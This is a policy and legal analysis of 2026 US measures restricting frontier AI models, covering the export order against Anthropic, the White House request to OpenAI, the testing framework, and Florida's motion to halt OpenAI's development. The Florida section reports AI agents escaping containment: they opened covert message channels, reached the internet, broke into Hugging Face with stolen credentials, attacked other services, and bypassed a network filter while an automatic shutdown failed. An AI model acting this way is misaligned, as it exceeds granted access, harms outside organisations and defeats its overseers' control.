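The government's best reply may be to point to *distillation*, in which somebody trains a model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes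 work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

The analogy helps but doesn't settle the matter, because the drafters expressly excluded object code and did not exclude AI models. Distillation is also a much better argument for limiting how many questions a customer may ask than for barring every foreign national from asking any.

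BIS's own past advice is probably the strongest evidence against the order. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that all three were still on BIS's website when the controls ended. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 that would extend export controls to remote access. They take it as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is weaker, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims, and this bill had not become law.

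The clause on military intelligence applies to a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick required a licence for foreign nationals of every country. The clause also covers the risk of diversion, so the government could argue that a user in a friendly country might pass the models' abilities on. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing military misuse, but it found no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement.

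The power over emerging technologies isn't tied to particular countries, but using it may require a procedure that the department skipped. In their letter of 18 June, the four House members said the 2018 law requires public notice and consultation between agencies before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. They asked whether it had done either. Kessler later explained that "is informed" letters don't need the interagency process used for licences, but that doesn't answer the members' question about the emerging-technology power, which the department's letter also cited.

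The Harvard Law Review essay makes one of the weaker objections to the order when it suggests that Fable 5 might escape the regulations because they exempt software that a company has disseminated widely. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, which depends on users never receiving the model. If they never receive it, Anthropic has hardly disseminated it, even though it has let a great many people use it.

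A different statute might not have helped the government either. The law behind the Treasury's sanctions reaches a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But that law bars restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The order's critics seem to have the stronger argument about customers, but the government's case is much stronger for employees who work with the weights.

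### The general rule on model weights that the government withdrew

The government had previously tried to control AI models with a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It put the weights of large AI models on the export control list for the first time and limited how many advanced chips companies could send to particular countries. A developer would have had to consider the rule before sending its weights abroad, whether or not anyone had found a jailbreak.

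On 13 May 2025, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" and imposed burdensome requirements on companies. Mayer Brown describes the result more cautiously as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, BIS lost the list entry that could have supported a control on Fable 5's weights.

Even if the rule had remained in force, it would not have authorised the June order, because it covered the weights, and a developer could have let foreigners use a hosted model without sending the weights anywhere. According to Mayer Brown, the rule also didn't say whether a model as a whole counts as technology.

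The administration rejected a general rule as too burdensome, then imposed a broader restriction on one company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order a remarkable contrast with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach. As a possible explanation, it suggests that a government that doesn't want general safety rules for AI may have only private, one-off orders available when a particular model alarms it. On this view, withdrawing the general rule made an ad hoc measure more likely.

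The lack of a general rule also made it easier to suspect a personal motive. Just Security noted that some people thought the government was singling Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The unequal treatment may instead have resulted from Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the problem. The quick settlement also suggests that the government was not simply punishing Anthropic, since the department could have kept the controls in place for months.

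### A customer's lawsuit

Anthropic was already fighting the government in two courts over the Pentagon's designation. It did not sue over the export order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

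Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. It argued that the directive went beyond the 2018 export control law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). Because that law exempts export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, a plaintiff has a better chance arguing that the department had no power to act than that it used its power unreasonably. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which the sanctions law protects.

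Anthropic had good reasons to leave the case to others. It was negotiating with the officials it would have had to sue, and on the day Legion sued, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. It had also recently filed confidentially to go public, so a quick settlement was probably worth more than a legal victory the following year.

The department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on them. Legion could use Fable 5 again, so the government could argue that there was no longer a live dispute. Federal courts sometimes continue a case if the defendant has voluntarily stopped the conduct being challenged but could easily resume it. Lutnick's statement on 26 June that he could adjust the requirements would have helped Legion argue that its case should continue.

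### What precedent the order left

The order set no legal precedent, because no court decided whether access to a hosted model is an export. BIS said in three opinions that remote use of software is generally not an export, but Lutnick assumed in his letter that it can be. Since June, developers can't safely rely on those opinions, though a court might still reject Lutnick's theory.

The department ended the order without giving up its claim that it could require a licence. Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", which implies that Anthropic had needed one until then. Gold reported that he went further in a public post, saying the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No statute requires an AI developer to get the Commerce Secretary's approval before offering a model, but one company had now waited for that approval, and Lutnick described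 giving it as if it were a normal part of his job.

The order set a considerable political precedent. Officials learned that a letter could take a frontier model offline within hours and bring its maker to daily talks. They could send a second letter without a vote in Congress or sign-off from other departments. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked who could say that the government would not do the same to "another company, like OpenAI", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

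In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under the June executive order, which set up a voluntary process for showing new models to officials before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that process. This is the kind of threat Wu defended, and it gives the voluntary process some force without a new rule. It also shows that a senior official was using the action against Anthropic to influence other developers, which is better evidence of a precedent effect than timing alone.

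The order could still lead to a general rule. Just Security notes that "is informed" letters often come before public restrictions, as they did for chips in 2022. Mayer Brown describes how BIS could make such a rule for AI, by placing models above some technical threshold in its temporary category for items not yet on the export control list. Kessler told the committee that he expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases, though he said he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

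To set a threshold, the department would have to make the choice that Hoefer described. If it restricted every model that can find and exploit software flaws, Anthropic's tests suggest that the rule would cover GPT-5.5 and even small models such as Haiku 4.5. If it restricted only models that add to what attackers can already do, BIS would have to keep measuring what every other model can do, including Chinese ones, and move the threshold each time those models improved.

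## GPT-5.6 and later frontier releases after the Fable order

Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, and released it to the public on 9 July. Nothing comparable seems to have happened to the more capable models that OpenAI and Anthropic released that autumn, although federal officials reviewed at least one of them before its release.

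### The request to OpenAI

*White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Raj called it the US government's first attempt to limit a frontier model before its public release.

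OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo on 25 June that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* quotes the memo, which The Information obtained. OpenAI announced the limited release the day after the memo and said the government had asked for it. The company complained that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

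OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to Trump-approved customers while officials carried out a cybersecurity review, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Gold that OpenAI accepted the limit as a path to a public launch.

The request and the order to Anthropic had similar aims but very different forms:

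| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices |
| Legal force | A licence requirement, backed by criminal and civil penalties | None; OpenAI could refuse |
| Timing | Three days after the launch | Before the public launch |
| Who could use the model | At first nobody; from 26 June, approved organisations could use Mythos 5 | Approved customers from the start |
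| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

The request to OpenAI did far less damage than the order to Anthropic. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new tool but did not lose one they were using. Officials approved customers one at a time, so OpenAI also did not have to find out every user's nationality, a requirement that Anthropic could meet only with a complete shutdown.

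The two arrangements had become much more alike by 26 June, when OpenAI announced its limited release and Lutnick let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again. Two of the most capable models in the world were then available only to organisations that the US government had accepted. The government restricted Mythos 5 under export law, whereas OpenAI had agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6.

The request doesn't quite meet the definition of an ad hoc measure, because OpenAI could refuse it. But the government obtained a similar result from a second developer within two weeks, and that would not be included in a count of formal orders alone.

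Gold also found that AI companies were confused about which part of the government was in charge, because the request had come from the White House and the order from the Commerce Department. A White House official would say only that the administration continued to work with the labs on "shared approaches".

### The executive order that came before both measures

The idea of sending a powerful model to selected partners first was already official policy when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to set up a voluntary process with four parts:

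- *A benchmark.* Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
- *A threshold.* The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.
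- *Early access.* A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- *Partner selection.* The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design all this. The Commerce Department, which would stop Fable 5 ten days later, had only a consulting role.

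The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though many summaries describe it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long a model may then stay with those partners. It also gives no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this kind of government role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

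The administration had considered a stricter order. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days for it. Trump called off a first signing in May, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

The final text states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. This gives developers limited protection, because it only keeps agencies from basing a licence requirement on this order, and a later section preserves all their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence from Anthropic under export law without formally contradicting the president. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form"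 but said it built "significant institutional architecture", including the classified tests and the review period.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since done the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On the day Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, OpenAI called for a binding national framework that would require CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder notes that mandatory reviews would also favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI.

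OpenAI's proposal is consistent with its complaint three weeks later. A company can welcome testing by a technical agency under rules that also bind its rivals, and still object to officials choosing its customers.

### Did the Fable order lead to the request?

Gold's source said the reason for the request was that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. If officials wanted every model of that strength to go to trusted partners first, the two measures had the same cause.

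Two facts support this explanation. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations since April, about 50 at first and about 200 from 2 June, according to Mondaq. The White House was therefore asking OpenAI for roughly what Anthropic had already chosen to do with a model of similar ability. Officials also left GPT-5.5 on the market, even though Anthropic reported that that model could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Their decision is easier to explain if they were concerned about models at the level of Mythos than if the Fable order had made them more willing to restrict models in general.

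The executive order supports the same conclusion. Raj reports that the White House made its request while developing the testing framework. The GPT-5.6 release looks like an early trial of the framework's partner stage, five weeks before the framework was finished. Similarly, officials had probably planned the general policy before they sent the 2022 chip letters to Nvidia and AMD.

The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because GPT-5.6 was nearly ready for release and late June was the obvious time to approach OpenAI under either one.

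However, a common cause does much more to explain why officials asked than why OpenAI agreed. Under the executive order, participation was voluntary, and the developer and the government were supposed to choose partners together. Altman described a stricter process in which the government approved each customer, and made clear that OpenAI would not have chosen it. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its newest product at a few hours' notice. In July, Kessler's warning to Congress made that pressure explicit.

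The Fable order probably contributed little to the White House's idea of a limited release, but it probably made the request much harder for OpenAI to refuse. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, including its long-standing testing agreement and its new contract with the Pentagon. The best evidence against a precedent effect would be a record of officials raising a limited release with OpenAI before 12 June, but no such record is public.

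### A framework that only some companies have seen

The White House finished the testing framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but revealed nothing about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's framework for overseeing the most advanced AI, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which cites Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the major labs had not seen the details of the finished version on the day the White House was due to brief them. The administration planned to share the criteria for covered models and the testing method only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official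 told Axios that a document doesn't have to be published just because it isn't classified.

The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Its researcher Tim Harper argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

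The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the Fable order has become a rule. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, had told CNN in June that the government's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He accepted that the government may recall a dangerous model, but wanted it to do so transparently and fairly. A framework that applies the same threshold to everyone should in principle make the treatment of developers less personal. But if outsiders can't see the threshold, they can't tell whether officials apply it equally, and a company that missed the briefing may not know whether its model is covered.

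Trump had asked for the framework before Anthropic launched Fable 5, and developers don't have to take part, so it doesn't codify the Fable order. Officials may still have used what they learned from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 when they wrote it. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, in which case it would mainly have formalised existing practice.

### GPT-6 Astra

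OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about a month after the White House finished the framework. It was the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

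That ability is far more serious than the one described in the Amazon report that led to the Fable order. If officials had only wanted to keep powerful hacking models from the public, Astra should have been their next target.

OpenAI itself decided how to stage the release of GPT-6 Astra. It started with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised the model to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the most powerful hacking capabilities. OpenAI had also slowed the release to do more safety testing after it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level.

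The government reviewed Astra by agreement with OpenAI. Altman said the company had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive", CBS News reported. Reviews are confidential, so officials could have suggested the staged release without the public knowing. But OpenAI publicly blamed the government for limiting GPT-5.6 and did not blame it for Astra's staged release, which makes a similar request less likely.

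Some of OpenAI's caution may have been anticipatory compliance. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February, four months before the Fable order. February was when it first treated a model as High, the level below Critical. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers that check for them, and looks for misuse afterwards. It added a new kind of classifier for GPT-5.6, the model the government had asked it to hold back. OpenAI doesn't attribute the new classifier to the government's review and may have planned it much earlier.

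### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic still sells a protected model to the public and a less protected one to selected organisations. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to all users. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to one of two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

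Anthropic runs these programmes itself, whereas in late June access to Mythos 5 depended on a list that Lutnick could change at will. Some business customers can now use Mythos 5.2 without joining a programme, through a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

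The UK's AI Security Institute and two private organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release. Help Net Security does not name an American agency among the testers. One may still have been involved, because Anthropic promised in June to give the government expanded access to such models, and neither side has to disclose a review.

One part of the June settlement has lasted. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, as happened when Fable 5 returned in July. But in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, much of what Fable 5.1 blocked was probably harmless, and the caution that Anthropic adopted to get its model back on sale now inconveniences users less.

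Anthropic's test results also show how hard it would be to draw a legal line around Mythos. The company tested whether its models could find 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. An official who considered Mythos too dangerous for general use would struggle to explain why Opus was safe without relying on its safeguards, although a difference of eight percentage points can matter a great deal to someone defending a large system. The government would then need a way to measure safeguards as well as abilities, and the public part of the executive order mentions only tests of abilities.

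### GPT-6.2

OpenAI skipped a version before its next major release, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI made this decision itself because it worried that the model might do things nobody had asked for, whereas the government had worried that people would misuse Fable 5.

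GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November in two versions, Astra and the cheaper Sol. Both reached the Critical level for hacking, and OpenAI offered them to ChatGPT subscribers and software developers, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development.

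Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given its most capable cybersecurity model only to vetted security teams because it considered a general release too risky. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that the company then sold comparable abilities to the general public, so banks must assume that attackers have the same tools as defenders. That probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Still, the argument closely resembles the case against Fable 5, though this time the government did not publicly object.

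### Why the later models escaped restriction

The pattern of autumn releases is evidence against the idea that capability alone led to the June measures. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which was about as capable as Mythos, but Astra was stronger and went on general sale within days.

Officials may have changed their approach because they were better prepared by September. In June they learned of a jailbreak after the launch and had no agreed process for handling it. By the time OpenAI released Astra, they had a classified test, a framework and a developer that had submitted its model for review. If that is the reason, the Fable order came from a brief period when officials were worried but unprepared.

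Hoefer's distinction between danger and added danger offers another explanation. Mythos stood out in April because few other systems could do what it did. Each later model of similar strength adds less to what attackers can already obtain, so restricting it achieves less. This explanation works better for GPT-6.2 than for the first Astra, which OpenAI described as a significant step up.

The Fable order may also have been so effective that officials haven't needed another. Developers now submit models for review and keep the riskiest functions for vetted customers, which is much of what the government wanted. OpenAI had safeguards before the order, so the order wasn't the only reason for this, but Kessler's warning gave companies a strong incentive to continue. If a developer released a Mythos-level model without a review or strong safeguards, and the Commerce Department sent it a letter,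 the Fable order would look much more like a standing threat than a one-off. The releases by OpenAI and Anthropic can't test this, because both companies had agreed to cooperate.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next step was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House presented the accord alongside another executive order, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

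The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the company behind Grok. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls.
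- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether the company is complying.

The controls are supposed to check whether models behave as intended and do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That addresses the problem that made OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1. None of the December commitments requires a company to get approval before a release or to limit who can use a model, so the accord doesn't turn the Fable order into a general rule. The government instead asked all six companies for the same voluntary commitments, so no company faces the burden alone, but it can't take them to court for breaking them.

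The accord could still become stricter in practice. If officials learn that an external auditor has found a problem at a company, they could use the finding to justify an order against that company. The companies have not said publicly whether the government will see the auditors' reports.

A few days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The Force has 120 days to report, and that deadline had not passed when it met the companies in December. Any binding duties it recommends would be the first general rules on frontier releases from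 this administration.

Clayton's appointment continues a shift of authority towards the security agencies. Under the June executive order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and the head of US intelligence now leads the wider policy. Intelligence agencies know a lot about hacking, but they seldom publish the reasons for their decisions. A developer that receives an unfavourable decision may find it even harder to learn how officials treated its rivals.

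The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. The task force is meant to keep foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated targets are people who attack or misuse the technology, not developers that release a model too early.

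### Whether another letter or a general rule has followed

A second order as broad as the one to Anthropic would be hard to hide, because customers would lose a product overnight. The general release of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 suggests that BIS did not impose such an order on them. But BIS doesn't publish its letters, and it could use one to impose a less visible restriction, such as requiring a licence before foreign employees handle a model's weights. The public might never find out unless the company disclosed it.

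Kessler had expected more rules for frontier releases, but the initiatives since his July testimony have relied on the companies' consent. This fits the administration's repeated promises not to burden the industry with regulation. A binding export rule for hosted models would also need a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's letter had. The Remote Access Security Act could provide one, but the House passed it before the Fable order, so it can't have been a response to the order.

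Engadget expects the Democratic congressional majorities elected in November to investigate how AI companies have behaved over the past two years, including their closeness to Trump. An investigation could force the publication of documents about the Fable order and the GPT-5.6 request. Those documents might show whether officials discussed the order when they decided on the request.

Other governments can't easily copy what the Commerce Department did. An export control works because the government that issues it has jurisdiction over the developer and its servers, and most frontier developers are American. A European or Asian government could block Fable 5 for its own residents, as Italy did with ChatGPT, but the model would stay available elsewhere. The June order also showed those governments that Washington can cut off their companies and public services from an American model without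 warning. They may respond by supporting their own developers, so a measure meant to keep control of a dangerous technology could lead more countries to build it.

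## Florida's request for a court order halting OpenAI's new models

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent approval of its safeguards. He filed the motion in the state's existing lawsuit against the company. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that court records showed the motion still pending in mid-November.

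Uthmeier's main demand would restrict OpenAI's work before there is a product to sell, whereas Italy, California and the US Commerce Department had all restricted existing products. No judge has granted the demand, so it is not yet an ad hoc measure.

### The lawsuit behind the motion

Uthmeier had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in the circuit court for Highlands County. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes an 83-page complaint with ten counts, all under Florida law. The main claims are:

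- *Deceptive practices*: OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe while hiding its risks, and collected children's data without their parents' consent.
- *Defective design*: OpenAI built an unsafe product, for example by leaving the free version without an age check.
- *Negligence and gross negligence*: OpenAI failed to take proper care. The state alleges that it cut the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch before Google.
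- *Public nuisance*: distributing ChatGPT in Florida harms the public at large.

The June lawsuit was about the product OpenAI was already selling. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the digital rights group EPIC, lists the orders Florida wanted, and a halt to development is not among them. Uthmeier added that demand after OpenAI's own systems repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers over the summer.

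The case's return to state court may also explain the timing of the motion. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the claim about children's data depended on a federal privacy law. The federal judge disagreed and sent the case back, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 10 September 2026). Uthmeier filed his motion less than three weeks later.

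### What the motion asks for

WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists six terms. OpenAI would have to:

- develop no new models until an independent third party has approved its safeguards;
- keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT;
- collect no data from under-13s unless it reliably checks ages and can verify that a parent has agreed;
- stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and warn users of its risks at every login;
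- stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as having feelings, consciousness or the capacity to think, including by using first-person language;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Only the first term concerns future models. As WPTV reports it, the term does not specify who would give the approval or by what standard. A judge would also have to decide when a "new model" begins. Developers constantly train small experimental models and adjust existing ones, so a ban read literally could stop routine fixes as well as the next flagship model. The federal process for reviewing frontier models is voluntary and applies shortly before release, so it does not settle the question.

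### Why the state wants to stop development

Most of the serious incidents in the motion involve *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. In the state's account, OpenAI began training agents in May to keep trying even when they had no legitimate way to finish a task. The agents discovered that they could exchange messages through an internal program called Artifactory and eventually reached the internet. OpenAI fixed that flaw, but a new group of agents, launched on 8 July, soon found the method again. They worked out that part of their evaluation ran on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 500 of them then broke into Hugging Face with stolen passwords and other credentials.

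The motion also covers an attack in May on RubyGems, a service for programmers, and attempted intrusions at the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In June an agent got into an Australian government website. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a routine disclosure inbox. WPTV says the site contained private healthcare information, while *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a Medicare statistics portal, which sounds less sensitive.

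A ban on releasing new models would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it happened while OpenAI was training and testing the agents. That timing is the best argument for restricting development itself, and it distinguishes this case from the Fable order, where officials worried about what users would do with a model.

### What Florida has to show

A party that wants a temporary injunction in Florida normally has to show that it is substantially likely to win the case, that it faces irreparable harm without the order, that money or another ordinary remedy would be inadequate, and that the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier argues that the state doesn't have to show irreparable harm or inadequate remedies, because Florida's consumer protection law expressly authorises injunctions. If he is right, the main issue becomes how likely the state is to win.

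That likelihood differs greatly between the terms. The ban on calling ChatGPT safe fits a law against deceptive marketing well, but the halt to development fits it badly because training an unreleased model doesn't mislead any customer. To get the halt, Florida needs its other claims, and the shortcut in the consumer protection law may not cover all of them.

The design claim may conflict with a halt on new models, because the usual remedy for a defective product is to repair it, and OpenAI may need a new model to repair ChatGPT. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product, as it argued in three federal lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A court that agreed would probably reject the design claim.

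Gross negligence seems a better basis for a halt, because the state can point to repeated failures and warnings from inside the company. Uthmeier quotes Paul Christiano, OpenAI's newest board member, who wrote that he did not think OpenAI was "currently on track" to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But a general warning doesn't establish that the next training run will harm anyone in Florida, and the agents' best-known victims were elsewhere.

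A public nuisance claim has succeeded against a technology company before. In August 2026, New Mexico won an order requiring Meta to pay $567 million to remedy a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million penalty. A jury had already found violations by then, whereas Florida wants its order before trial.

Some of the other terms, particularly the ban on first-person language, may conflict with the right to free speech. In August 2025 a federal judge denied Uthmeier's similar request for a temporary injunction against Snapchat because Florida's law on children's social media accounts was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). That ruling matters less now because Florida recently won the reversal of a separate order that had blocked the law.

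Uthmeier also uses Altman's own words. Five days before the motion, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Altman's statements are useful evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but they are not consent to this order, because someone can want the whole industry to slow down without agreeing to stop alone.

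### Whether a Florida judge could stop work in another state

A Florida judge might be able to halt OpenAI's research even though the company is headquartered in California. A court with authority over a company can generally order it to stop doing something anywhere and punish it if it refuses.

It is less clear whether the court has that authority for this particular claim. When a company is based elsewhere, the dispute usually has to be connected to what the company does in the state. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to Floridians, so the claims about marketing and children are clearly connected, but the training of an unreleased model in another state is much less clearly connected. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him personally. The US Constitution also limits how far a state may control business that takes place entirely outside it, although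 the boundary is unclear.

A judge with these doubts could instead bar OpenAI from offering new models in Florida until a third party approves the safeguards. That order would be easier to defend, but it would not stop agents from escaping during training.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI had already suspended training of its most capable models when Florida filed its motion. The suspension followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed (Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026)).

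After the motion, OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would not resume training until it had additional safeguards, and would work with Florida on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since an order against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to build similar systems. Stan notes that Anthropic was investigating incidents of its own. But a defendant usually can't avoid an injunction by showing that its competitors do the same thing.

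OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after Florida filed. The public learned of this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Until then, anyone relying on Pusateri's statement could reasonably have thought the pause was still in place.

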